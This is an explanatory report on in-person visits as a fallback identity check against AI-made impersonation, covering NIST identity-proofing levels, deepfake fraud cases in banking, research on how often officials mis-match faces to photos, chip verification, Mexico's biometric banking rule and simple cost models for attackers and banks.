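# Physical presence as a fallback check against AI impersonation, and its limits

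## What AI impersonation has weakened, and what a visit can prove

Physical presence is an old way to check someone's identity. The person goes to a place where an official, or a device the official controls, can examine them and their papers. Over the past two decades, banks, benefit agencies, notaries and employers moved much of this work to phones and websites, so customers could open an account or replace a lost password from home. These remote checks depend on voices, faces and pictures of documents. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now imitate all three, and it no longer takes much skill to make a deepfake, which is AI-made audio, image or video that imitates a real person.

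Some organisations have responded by going back to asking people to come in. They generally use visits as a fallback when their ordinary remote checks fail or can't be trusted. Visits matter most where one mistake is expensive, such as when opening an account, sending a large transfer, changing where a benefit is paid or selling a house.

### Proofing, authentication and recovery

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes identity guidelines for federal agencies that private organisations may also adopt. NIST's *Glossary* defines identity proofing as collecting, validating and verifying information about a person to gain confidence that they are who they claim to be. It normally happens once, before the person has an account. Validating a passport means confirming that it is authentic and accurate and belongs to a real person.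 Verifying the applicant means confirming that they are that person. A stolen passport would easily pass validation, but the thief presenting it should fail verification.

Authentication comes later, each time the user returns, and it is a narrower job. The user shows control of something tied to the account at enrolment, such as a password, a phone or a security key. A bank can do this without looking at anybody's face, and a cloned voice is useless against a security key. (A bank that recognises its callers by voice is in a worse position.)

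Account recovery is for users who have lost whatever they normally authenticate with. NIST's current rules, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), allow four main methods. The user can enter a recovery code saved at enrolment, receive a new code at an address already on file, have a code sent to a trusted friend or relative, or repeat part of identity proofing. The provider must always send a notice of the recovery so that the real owner can object.

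Older NIST guidance, *B.5 Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, calls account recovery "the weak point of many authentication systems". A thief who convinces the provider that he is the account holder and has lost his phone can enroll a new one and bypass every other safeguard on the account.

Some account recovery methods are not exposed to AI impersonation. A long random code on a sheet of paper, for example, has no face or voice to copy. But people lose the paper or never print it, and someone who loses a phone may lose the phone number and the mailbox along with it. They then have to go through identity proofing again. If they do this by selfie or by talking to a call-centre agent, the account's security rests on evidence that AI imitates well. A fallback is needed most at this point, and an in-person visit is the obvious candidate. For accounts with its highest level of both proofing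 and authentication, NIST already requires something close to a visit. The provider must match the person's biometrics, such as a face or fingerprint, against those it collected at an original on-site session.

### How remote checks fail

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. The message called for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to rescue a foreign deal, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). Callers then confirmed the instruction by phone, using AI to copy the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini told his finance department to pay, and €95 million went to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong.

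Most of this comes from Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The sources said about €53 million was recovered and about €36 million was missing, a total of €89 million. These figures are approximate at best. The sources also said that neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive was under investigation, and that Milan prosecutors were investigating a foreign national for computer fraud.

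A careful person who receives an odd message looks for confirmation from somebody else, and in this fraud the fraudsters used a cloned voice to provide it. They also backed the request with 11 forged documents, according to *Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA*, a report on a French site for software developers. The year before, other fraudsters had copied an Italian minister's voice to get nearly €1 million from the businessman Massimo Moratti, though he later got the money back.

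Fideuram's chairman relied on an informal check, a plausible voice on the telephone. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO used a formal one, in which applicants photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and software compares the two faces. One man got past this check dozens of times with doctored images of his own face. According to DutchNews.nl's report from his trial, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an online advert for a flat in Amsterdam and been asked for a copy of their ID. The scheme failed when one application paired a woman's document with a selfie of a man.

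The defendant denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and made the images. The judges convicted him in June 2026. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026), which carries the opening of a Dutch newspaper report, says he opened 47 accounts and was sentenced to two and a half years, six months of it suspended. He must also pay the bank more than €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Some of the accounts were mule accounts, used to receive and pass on money stolen through bank-helpdesk fraud, in which criminals phone people while posing as their bank.

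Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud* explains the weakness in ABN AMRO's software well, though Brightside sells training against this kind of crime. Comparing a selfie with a document tests whether the two pictures are consistent, not whether a living person is in front of the camera at that moment. Anyone who can blend his own features into the victim's photograph can therefore pass the check. A human reviewer noticed the man's face on the woman's application.

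The usual answer is a liveness check, a test meant to show that a living person is there, for instance by having the applicant turn their head or blink. Liveness checks were designed to stop presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photo or wears a mask in front of the camera. Attackers have two main ways round them. In a live face swap, software redraws the operator's face as someone else's, frame by frame, so the false face turns and blinks when the operator does. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds prepared video into the process in place of the camera's own picture. Brightside, relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes about two dozen Telegram channels selling stolen biometric data, deepfake generators and virtual-camera software for feeding false video into the check.

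Documents have a similar problem. When a customer uploads a picture of a driving licence, the bank receives only an image file, which generative AI can produce. The bank can't examine the paper, raised print or chip, and there may be no physical card. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* mentions AI-generated forged documents, but treats AI as a way to carry out or scale up older threats, such as forged evidence and stolen identities, rather than as a separate kind of threat. That seems right for the cases so far. For forgery, NIST also recommends the older remedies of inspecting the document's physical or digital security features and checking its details against a reliable source.

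It is hard to say how often this happens. Brightside cites a Hong Kong ring, broken up in April 2025, that merged its members' faces with the photographs on 21 stolen identity cards and made 44 account applications, about 30 of them successful. That is a high success rate, but it comes from one ring and one kind of check. The Hong Kong government counted only three fraud cases involving deepfakes in the first eleven months of 2024, though the true number is probably higher because police can only count the deepfakes that someone has recognised. The large percentages in circulation come mostly from companies that sell deepfake detection.

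### Five things a visit should establish

A visit to a counter should establish five things: a living person is present, that person matches the document, the document is genuine, the person is acting freely, and the official records all this honestly. Any one of these can fail while the other four hold.

A visit has its clearest advantage in checking the body. An injection attack requires access to the feed, which is easy for an attacker to get on his own phone and much harder on equipment behind the bank's counter. A visitor could still wear a mask, and a later section discusses the more exotic possibility of a robot.

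Matching a person to a document is difficult. A thief who resembles the owner of a stolen passport is present, carries a genuine document and acts of his own free will, and the clerk may record in good faith that the faces match. (The next section gives the error rates.) The comparison also depends on a reliable reference image. Suppose a fraudster opened an account with a selfie that blends his face with the victim's, as in Amsterdam, and later asks for a new card in person. If the clerk looks only at the face on file, he will be compared with an image that is partly his own. A visit at the recovery stage cannot correct a bad enrolment unless the official checks a trustworthy document or an independent record.

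A forger can make an ID card with his own photograph beside the victim's name, so his face matches the card. If the clerk knows what to look for and takes the time, a visit tests the document better than an uploaded picture does, because the clerk can feel the card, tilt it and read its chip.

A customer may present her own genuine passport while a fraudster coaches her through an earpiece or a relative who is pressuring her waits in the car. NIST lists on-site proofing with an official in attendance among its remedies for social engineering, the manipulation of people into acting against their own interests, along with training staff to notice coercion or distress. The list gives no figures for how well any of these measures works. A customer can also act freely but dishonestly. A man who opens an account in his own name for a fee, then hands the card to a gang, passes on all five points,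 and the gang gets a mule account opened with genuine documents.

Finally, an insider, meaning an employee who uses their position to commit or assist fraud, can record a visit that never took place or accept a face that does not match. NIST classes insider threats as attacks on infrastructure and leaves them to general security controls, outside its guidance on proofing, but when an organisation falls back on visits, the check depends partly on the clerk's honesty.

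### Who is proving identity to whom

All five points concern a bank's doubt about a customer, which the customer removes by turning up. In many of the most expensive impersonations, the customer is the one being deceived, and a branch visit helps much less.

The standard example is the fraud against Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm. In January 2024 a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious but put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. The South China Morning Post reported that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million).

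The Hong Kong government described the call as a fabricated, pre-recorded video conference. According to China Daily (2024), the fraudsters built it from publicly available clips, had no real interaction with the employee, and ended the meeting after giving their instructions, then continued by instant message. So the best-known deepfake fraud of its year did not involve a live face swap. Asking an unexpected question and waiting for the answer might have exposed it. The employee discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office, according to Construction Management.

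If Arup's bank had insisted on seeing the employee in person before each of the 15 transfers, he would have passed every time. He had a genuine identity card, nobody was threatening him, and an honest clerk would have recorded a proper visit. At most, the clerk might have asked an awkward question, or the trip might have given him a day to think. Delay has some value, and savings locks, which a later section describes, depend partly on it. But the finance chief, whose identity was in doubt, would not have been at the counter. The same goes for Fideuram, where the real chairman gave the order.

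Sometimes the impostor poses as the bank. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Rotterdam police arrest AI scammers over €400k thefts* that in October 2026 police in Rotterdam arrested two men over a fake bank helpdesk that took nearly €400,000 from 170 people. The callers had their victims install an app that could read the chip in their bank cards. A visit would have helped, because a customer who walks into a branch she already knows can be fairly sure she is dealing with her bank. But she has to think of going, and a caller who has just told her that her money is in danger will try to keep her on the line.

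A bank visit helps a relative less than it helps a customer. A mother who hears her son's voice asking for money can't verify the call at a branch, because his identity is in doubt, not hers. She needs to see him or call him herself. Brightside similarly advises companies to call back on a number from their own records, never one that came with the request. At Fideuram, the fraudsters placed the confirming phone call themselves.

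## How identity is checked at a counter, and how often the check fails

When a bank doubts a customer's identity, a visit protects the bank only as well as the clerk's checks do. Suppose a woman comes in to open an account. The clerk tilts her identity card and feels the print, or puts the card on a reader that scans its security features or chip. The clerk then looks up her name, date of birth and document number in the issuer's records or another reliable source, and compares the card's photo with her face. Some counters also have a fingerprint reader or a camera, and software compares the new sample with a stored one. Last, the clerk records what she presented and the result of each check.

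In NIST's guidelines, Temoshok and colleagues add a first step called resolution. The provider must narrow the claim to a single real person, since a bank may have several customers with the same name. The provider then validates the papers and verifies the person.

Each of these checks stops a different kind of fraud. The lookup catches a card in the name of someone who doesn't exist, but it misses a forgery that puts the thief's photo beside a real victim's details unless the issuer also returns a picture or a biometric. Otherwise, the clerk has to spot the forgery or read the chip. Only comparing faces can catch a lookalike with a genuine card.

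Under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, a provider working at the middle of three levels must record how it verified each person. If it didn't use an automated biometric comparison, it must also record whether it relied on a code sent by post or a visual check by a person. Another organisation that relies on the account can use this record to judge how far to trust it, assuming the clerk was honest. A later section examines that assumption.

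### What the US guidelines ask for

NIST designed level 1 to limit mass automated sign-ups. Level 2 also covers targeted attacks, such as basic forgery and the use of stolen documents. Level 3 covers attacks by more sophisticated attackers with better forgeries. A provider can reach the first two levels in any of four ways, but only one of them meets level 3.

| Type of proofing | Who does the checking | Does the provider control the place and equipment? | Highest level |
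|---|---|---|---|
| Remote unattended | Software | No | 2 |
| Remote attended | Trained agent, over secure video | No | 2 |
| On-site unattended | Software, at a kiosk | Yes | 2 |
| On-site attended | Trained agent, in the room or on a kiosk screen | Yes | 3 |

Level 3 is no stricter than level 2 about documents. At both levels, the applicant can bring one document of the strongest class, such as a passport with a chip, whose contents and issuer can be verified cryptographically. Otherwise she needs two weaker documents, at least one of them from the middle class. A student or employee card may count towards the lowest class. Both levels also allow the same ways of validating documents. An agent may feel a document for its security features, but may also just look at it or scan it.

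At level 3, the provider must also supply the sensors, take a biometric sample such as a fingerprint, and keep it. The agent must inspect the finger or face for putty, glue or anything else unnatural, and make sure that the sample comes from the applicant. Agents also need training to notice coercion and a discreet way to flag suspected fraud. The applicant must receive or enrol her first authenticator, such as a security key, on site with an agent. If that happens on another day, the provider must compare a fresh biometric sample with the stored one, so that one person can't pass the check and another collect the key.

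NIST lets a provider use a kiosk where the agent appears remotely on a screen, as long as the agent watches the whole session in high-resolution video, the kiosk has built-in scanners, and technicians inspect it regularly for tampering. An applicant could therefore pass the strictest American standard without being in the same room as any official. Her presence at the kiosk still matters because it puts her in front of a camera that the provider controls.

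Remote attended proofing lacks that control. The applicant must stay in view during every step, the picture must be clear enough to inspect a document, and the agent must have the same training about coercion. A provider that uses video also needs defences against injected and altered footage, since the feed comes from the applicant's own phone or laptop. Remote unattended proofing has no agent to ask the applicant probing questions.

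At identity assurance level 2, NIST requires a provider at a staffed counter to verify only that the applicant owns the strongest document she presents. For the other three types of identity proofing, the provider must verify that she owns every document.

Level 3 is surprisingly lenient about how the provider compares the applicant's face with the photo on her document. The provider may use software or let the agent do it by eye. The biometric sample doesn't make up for this leniency, because the provider keeps it mainly for later use, and a later match can't correct a bad enrolment.

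### How well people match a face to a photo

People are poor at matching a photo to a face they don't know. In a classic study from the 1990s, the psychologists Richard Kemp, Nicola Towell and Graham Pike tested whether photos on credit cards would reduce fraud. They asked 44 undergraduates to buy goods in supermarkets with cards that bore genuine signatures and a photo. Some photos were recent pictures of the shopper, some showed the shopper with a changed appearance, and others showed a different person, who either did or didn't look like the shopper. According to Times Higher Education, cashiers accepted half of the fraudulent cards and turned away many honest shoppers. The researchers concluded that photo cards would do little to detect fraud.

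*Who is the Usual Suspect?*, a later paper on face matching, points out that the cashiers were experienced. Still, a cashier with a queue and no personal stake in the bank's money has little reason to look closely. A clerk about to open an account might do better.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at their own desks in the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Thirty-four students came up to the desks with numbered cards. When an officer typed in a student's number, a laptop showed a photo for ten seconds. About half the time the photo was of that student, and otherwise it was of the student in the group who looked most like them. The students couldn't see the screen and didn't know when they were impostors, so their behaviour couldn't reveal whether the photo was theirs.

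The officers rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. In some ways the test was easier than detecting real fraud. The researchers had taken the photos only days before, and they had to pick each lookalike from a small and varied group of students of the same sex. A criminal with a few hundred stolen documents can choose a better match, or change his hair. But a real clerk can take more than ten seconds, ask questions and notice nervousness. The 14% rate is hard to find reassuring, though it doesn't predict how often checks at a bank branch would fail.

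Two years later the team ran another test, in which 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photos, some of them from current passports and driving licences. The two groups together were right on 89.4% of pairs showing different people, but on only 70.9% of pairs showing the same person. So an ageing photo mainly causes trouble for honest customers, who look less like their own passport pictures over the years without coming to look more like anyone else's. Similarly, *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* describes an experiment in which people recognised 90% of matching pairs when both photos came from the same day and 70% when they were months apart.

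Neither experience nor training seemed to help. The Sydney officers averaged more than eight years in the job, but the long-serving ones did no better than the recruits. Nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. On the standard Glasgow Face Matching Test, officers scored 79.2% against 81.3% for the general population, a difference that could be due to chance. In the photo test, they took much longer than the students and did slightly better in one of the four conditions.

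White and colleagues suggest that passport officers don't improve because they rarely find out when they were wrong, such as when they issued a passport to an impostor. People may also not realise how hard it is to match unfamiliar faces, because recognising someone they know is so easy. *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* reports that observers made errors on about 30% of trials when they had to find a stranger in a line-up of ten good photos, yet people recognise familiar faces even in very poor conditions. So a clerk who has served a customer for years has a different and much easier task than one who has never seen her before.

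Some people in the Sydney tests got everything right, while others scored under 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. Other research has found that these differences are stable when people repeat the same test. Training that gives people feedback on their answers has produced only modest gains, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff for their aptitude. A bank could do this cheaply by testing its staff and sending doubtful cases to the best scorers. It is unclear whether those scorers would stay as accurate through a full day of ordinary customers.

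### Why the rare impostor gets through

About half the photos in the Sydney test were fraudulent, but nearly everybody at a real counter is honest, which makes impostors harder to catch. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found that people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when mismatches made up half of the trials, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. People who search images for rare targets have the same difficulty, and they miss more as time goes on. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that professional security staff also failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare.

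A sensible clerk drifts towards saying yes because most of the customers a clerk rejects are likely to be honest, as a rough calculation shows. In July 2025 Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, cited about 250 current accounts opened online with deepfakes or false identities, out of 500,000 new accounts, according to Keesing Technologies' *Beyond frictionless KYC* (KYC, "know your customer", is the banks' term for identity checks). If the same share of impostors, one in 2,000, came to a counter and clerks were exactly as accurate as the Sydney officers, they would stop 215 of the 250 and let 35 through. They would also wrongly reject about 30,000 honest customers, or roughly 140 for every impostor they caught.

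No bank or clerk would tolerate that many false alarms for long. Clerks whose suspicions are wrong 140 times for every time they are right will learn to ignore them. If they relaxed until they missed half the impostors, as in the experiment with rare mismatches, 125 of the 250 would get their accounts. Even that experiment had one mismatch in ten, far more than a branch is likely to see. Much therefore depends on what clerks can do when they have doubts. A clerk who can ask for a second document or run a fingerprint check has less reason to ignore a suspicion than one who must either accept the customer or send her home.

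Software is one such second opinion, and it applies the same threshold to every customer. But the automated face recognition paper found that while the software helped people spot mismatches when these were rare, it could also bias them. That is a problem if the clerk is there to catch the software's mistakes. Most earlier experiments that paired people with software used equal numbers of matches and mismatches, so they may have overstated how well the pairing would work at a counter.

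### Counterfeit cards and what a chip proves

The face-matching studies did not test whether people can detect forged cards. The officers in Sydney saw a photo on a laptop and had no card to bend. A bank clerk also has to judge whether the card is genuine, so a visit in person changes what a forger has to produce.

A forger needs a physical document to pass a check at a counter. AI can give him a convincing portrait and layout, but he still has to reproduce the light-sensitive strips, ghost images and materials that issuers build into their cards. For this reason, Keesing Technologies, which earns its money from document checking, wants banks to go back to inspecting originals. It is far from clear how often an ordinary clerk spots a good counterfeit. A clerk who doesn't know what a foreign driving licence should feel like learns little from holding one.

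Reading the chip takes most of that judgement away from the clerk. The authority that issues a passport stores the holder's details and photo on the chip and adds a digital signature made with a secret key. The reader checks the signature with the matching public key. If a forger changes even one letter of the name, or swaps the photo, the check fails, because he can't sign the altered data without the secret key. NIST requires this kind of check for its strongest class of documents, including a check that the key belongs to the issuer. If the clerk then compares the visitor with the photo from the chip instead of the one printed on the page, replacing the printed photo doesn't help a thief.

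A valid chip doesn't show who is holding the passport. Some smart cards and phone wallets require a PIN or a fingerprint before they release their contents, and NIST accepts this as evidence that the holder is the owner. A passport doesn't require either, so NIST requires another step, such as a face comparison or a code sent by post. The chip's signature also doesn't show that the information given to the issuer was correct. If the issuer accepted a portrait blended from two people's faces, the portrait would have a valid signature, and both people might pass.

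In Keesing's own review of fraud cases, many criminals didn't need to clone a chip, because the process quietly fell back on weaker checks when a chip was missing or damaged. The company recommends treating a failed read as a warning sign. NIST's evidence rules have a similar effect. If the provider can't verify a passport's chip, the passport drops to the middle class of evidence, provided it passes another test. The applicant then needs a second document in the same name to reach level 2 or 3, whether the chip was disabled on purpose or damaged by accident.

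### Mexico takes the comparison away from the clerk

Mexico's bank regulator, the National Banking and Securities Commission, requires banks to collect biometrics rather than rely on clerks' judgment alone. Since 2018, banks have had to take customers' fingerprints when opening accounts, according to Hernández (2026), *Banca está lista para la biometría facial a clientes*. On 1 July 2026, the regulator added a requirement for facial biometrics. The resolution took effect the next day and gave banks up to 90 working days to comply, a period that ended around the start of November, according to the Mexican Supreme Court's summary of the official gazette (SCJN, *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación*, 2026).

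When a customer presents a voter card or passport in person, the bank takes a fingerprint or an image of the face and compares it online with the records of the National Electoral Institute, the foreign ministry, the tax authority or another competent agency. Basham's *Resolution amending the General provisions applicable to credit institutions* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a minimum match of 90%. This is how closely the two samples must agree, not how often the system is right. How many impostors would pass also depends on the software.

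Changing the reference image matters more than the threshold. A counterfeit voter card with the thief's photo might fool a clerk, but it shouldn't fool this system, which ignores the photo on the card and uses the one in the electoral institute's records. The result also doesn't depend on whether the clerk has seen 200 honest customers that morning.

Lawyers and reporters disagree on whether banks must now use facial recognition. Basham describes it as a requirement. Hernández reports that the technical conditions bind the banks that decide to use it, and a newspaper item in the daily press digest of the Mexican bankers' association, ABM (2026), also describes it as optional. The optional reading fits better with how the banks have behaved. In July, Enrique Majos, who runs the financial group Gentera, said that it was still in the final stage of getting its fingerprint system authorised,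 and that facial recognition would follow over several months.

The rule covers riskier transactions. Facephi, which sells facial recognition to banks, lists these in *Facial Biometrics in Mexican Banking* (2026) as transactions on ordinary accounts with no deposit limit and some on the tier below. It says the technical annex requires a liveness check that meets an international standard for detecting presentation attacks. In *The CNBV’s Biometric Reform* (2026), Facephi says banks had long treated a customer's presence in the branch as much of the proof of identity, and that the rule ends this. Facephi has a commercial interest in this claim, but it seems fair.

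After the first match, a bank can store the customer's biometrics and check later visits against its own database. In *The Face as a Key*, Porraz Capetillo (2026) writes that banks can either query the electoral institute for each transaction, which costs less and leaves them with less data to guard, or build their own database and depend less on an outside service. Porraz Capetillo, who runs a security company, warns that a bank with its own database must protect data that nobody can reset after a theft. If an impostor passes the first comparison, the database will also hold his biometrics and keep confirming him, as under NIST's level 3. The rule forbids banks to sell or share these databases, which limits the damage from a leak but also prevents one bank from using another's records to catch him.

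At a Mexican counter, the clerk still has to check that the finger on the reader belongs to the customer and that she isn't wearing a mask (covered in a later section). Other transactions still depend on the clerk's visual check. Under a separate industry commitment that took effect in July, branches ask for identification from anyone depositing or withdrawing 140,000 pesos (about US$8,000) or more in cash. Each bank decides whether an official ID is enough or whether to take biometrics as well, according to the association's digest of 6 July, ABM (2026). The same branch could therefore check some customers against the electoral roll and others only against an ID card.

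### How much of this needs the customer in the room

Much of the protection at a good counter comes from checking the document and the issuer's records, and a bank can do both remotely. Remote services already ask customers to read a passport chip with a phone, and software can compare a selfie with the photo on the chip. A remote check that does all this may well be stronger against forged documents than a clerk's glance at a printed card.

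An in-person visit lets the institution control the camera and the fingerprint reader. This is its most reliable benefit, because no document or database can provide that control. The clerk can also handle the card, which matters most where cards have no chip and the issuer's record has no photo. The clerk may also notice that the customer is frightened.

Physical presence is least effective against a lookalike with a stolen genuine passport, because the check then relies on the clerk comparing a face with a photo. Researchers have measured that step better than any other part of the check and found it the weakest. To catch the lookalike, a bank would gain more from linking its counters to the issuer's photos or fingerprints than from telling its clerks to look longer. Without such a link, his chance of getting through is perhaps one in seven on the Sydney figures, and up to one in two if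 clerks rarely meet such impostors. But he still has to walk in, show his own face to the clerk and any cameras, and wait while somebody examines his passport.

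## Why a visit costs an impostor more, and how often one is needed

A clerk who misses one lookalike in seven still protects a bank, because most impostors never come to the counter. An impostor who attacks a bank's app can run the same software against thousands of accounts overnight, from a country whose police will never look for him. To attack branches, he has to visit them one at a time, and a suspicious clerk can keep him talking while a colleague calls the police.

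*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) gives the general form of this argument. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. Spam meets this definition, but attacks that take some effort for each target do not. His plainest example is an attack that requires getting physically close to the target, since getting close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one. IDPro, a professional association for people who build identity systems, applies the same reasoning to customers who recover an account by showing ID at a branch. It acknowledges that this method is open to fraud, but judges the risk of an attack at scale to be much lower than for a purely online service.

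AI has made the argument stronger. Herley counted carefully researched phishing emails and long confidence tricks as non-scalable, because a person had to study and talk to each victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) likewise notes that tailoring an attack to its victim has traditionally taken a lot of human work. Language models can now do much of that work, but they can't visit a branch.

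### The attacker's sum

An impostor who cares only about money will make an attempt if its expected profit is above zero. That profit is

p·G − c − q·L

where p is the chance of success, G the takings if he succeeds, c the cost of the attempt, q the chance of arrest and L what an arrest would cost him, expressed in money. Herley's own condition is simply that the average gain must exceed the cost, with failed attempts included in the average. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) uses a similar sum for phishing and prices the attacker's time at an hourly wage. Arrest gets its own term here because a visit changes it so much. The sum also lets a man succeed and still be arrested, since the police may identify him from the branch's camera recording a month later.

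The table uses invented figures.

| | Remote attempt | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Takings (G) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the attempt (c) | $1 | $500 |
| Chance of arrest (q) | Close to 0 | 0.1 |
| Cost of an arrest (L) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected profit | $19 | −$4,500 |

A visit is 300 times as likely to succeed as a remote attempt, but it loses money on average. It brings in an average of $6,000 and costs $500 for travel and forged papers, plus $10,000 for the risk of arrest. The impostor would break even only if he could take $35,000 in a successful visit. A remote attempt earns an average of $19, but software can make 10,000 of them for an expected $190,000. An impostor who kept visiting branches would, on average, be arrested on his tenth visit.

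The remote figure depends heavily on the fraudster going unpunished. If he also stood to lose $100,000 when arrested, a one in 5,000 chance of arrest per attempt would turn his expected $19 gain into a small loss. Remote fraudsters are sometimes caught. The man who opened dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO from his computer was convicted.

Remote fraudsters also have to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief needs a money mule to turn the stolen balance into a payment that nobody can recall. Herley argues that a mule can be used only once or twice, and that the difficulty of recruiting mules limits this kind of crime more than the difficulty of stealing passwords. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes the same limit for gangs that defraud online platforms. These gangs can spread the cost of software and devices over many attempts,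 but must pay for bank cards and mules each time. In the invented example, 10,000 attempts produce ten successes, and the gang would need five to ten mules to collect the money.

Remote account opening weakens this limit. If a doctored selfie is enough to open an account, the gang can make its own mule accounts as cheaply as its other fakes. A bank that requires a visit to open an account therefore also protects customers of other banks, whose stolen money would otherwise have passed through it. The gang can still pay real people to open accounts in their own names, and a later section covers what they charge.

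### What impostors have taken at real counters

American prosecutions give some real figures to set beside the invented ones, though they cover only people who got caught.

A visit can take an impostor considerable time and several people. The IRS's *Bronx man going to prison for bank fraud conspiracy and ID theft* describes a gang that recruited someone in Connecticut in January 2025 to pose as bank customers. The recruit and three other members spent nine days driving to four branches, first in Delaware, New York and Pennsylvania, then another in New York.

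Impostors can also take large sums in person. US prosecutors accuse a man of impersonating at least 11 bank customers between December 2022 and March 2025, using driving licences with their details and his photo. The Daily Hodl's *Scammers Allegedly Drain $1,200,000 From US Banks, Impersonate at Least 20 Customers* (2026) puts his withdrawals at $674,000, or about $61,000 per customer. That is well above the invented break-even point, though the amount per visit would be lower if he went back several times for each customer. If the charges are true, he also continued for more than two years while cameras presumably recorded him. Rokhy's *Scammer Causes Banks To Lose $780,837 After Running Elaborate Cash Heist* (2025) describes a man who organised thefts from 11 branches, averaging about $71,000 per branch, and received a five-year sentence.

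Another case doesn't fit the example well. The U.S. Department of Justice says a group conspired in June 2023 to use fake ID cards to cash 178 fraudulent paycheques, worth $299,474, at five branches of a local bank and three cheque-cashing businesses. One member got 27 months in prison. The cheques averaged less than $1,700 each. If an arrest again costs $100,000, the group could have expected a profit only if the chance of arrest was below 1.7% per cheque, even if every cheque had gone through at no cost. Perhaps staff didn't look closely at people cashing ordinary-looking paycheques, or the group misjudged the risk. Either way, having to appear in person deters only people who expect to be checked.

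Some organisers send others to the counter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of bank fraud ring, who conspired with insider to drain accounts* describes a 23-year-old who advertised fake IDs on social media and recruited people to use them with account information from an insider. The gang stole more than $345,000 from a credit union in Washington state, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. When a recruit is arrested, the organiser may lose only a helper, so his own L is much smaller. It isn't zero, because the recruit can name him and the adverts lead back to him.

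The insider's information was valuable for a reason Herley gave in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. An attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people than a spammer, so he needs victims worth more than average and a way to identify them. Bank balances are hard to see from outside, so an impostor who doesn't know the balance may risk arrest for an account with $200 in it.

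### Why a large sum is still worth a visit

If the target is the sale of a $1 million house and the other invented figures for a visit stay the same, the expected profit is $289,500. Even if arrest were certain, it would still be $199,500, provided that the gang got the money away first, so more cameras or police won't make the attempt unprofitable. For that, the bank or notary would have to cut the chance of success to about 1%, but clerks who performed like the passport officers in Sydney would accept a lookalike 14% of the time.

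A gang with money can also spend more on each visit. Suppose it is trying to steal $1 million. If another $20,000 for a better forgery and a closer lookalike raised its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, its expected profit would rise by $180,000. Requiring a visit therefore works well against a gang that wants $20,000 from each of a thousand people, but much less well against one that wants $1 million from a single person. For the largest sums, the visit needs to include stronger checks, such as a comparison with the photo or fingerprints the ID's issuer has on file.

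British figures are consistent with this, although they concern a different crime. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, counts payments that fraudsters tricked customers into making. In 2025 victims made 1% of these payments in branches, but those payments accounted for 6% of the money, £35.8 million out of £576.4 million. The average was about £6,800 in a branch and £740 on a mobile app. An identity check would not have stopped these payments, because the real account holders made them. People also tend to use branches for larger payments, so this is weak evidence that having to visit a branch discourages small frauds more than large ones.

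### When a visit is worth its cost to the defender

A visit also costs the bank and its honest customers something. Requiring one is worthwhile when

f·r·S > v + x·H

Here f is the share of requests that are fraudulent, r is the share of those frauds that a visit would stop, and S is the average loss per fraud. The cost of the visit, including the customer's time and travel, is v, x is the share of genuine customers who give up because they have to come in, and H is the harm each of them suffers.

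For an ordinary new account, the left side is tiny. UK Finance counted 21,141 cases in 2025 in which criminals used stolen or fake documents to open a card account in another person's name. The industry lost £16.1 million to these cases, or about £760 each. UK Finance gives no fraud rate, so this estimate uses the Italian figure from the last section, one bad account in 2,000. If clerks catch 86% of impostors, as in Sydney, a visit would save about 33 pence per applicant, which is less than any visit costs.

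Suppose that a visit costs £10 and that 2% of genuine applicants give up, each suffering £500 of harm (these three figures are invented). The right side is then £20, and the average fraud would have to cost about £46,500 before the visit paid for itself. Better clerks would hardly change this, since the threshold would still be £40,000 if they caught every impostor.

The result is very different for a riskier request. A customer might report a lost phone, ask to enrol a new one and want £50,000 sent the same day to a new payee. If one such request in 50 is fraudulent, again an invented rate, a visit saves £860 on average. A bank therefore gains most by reserving visits for requests that are both unusually suspicious and unusually large.

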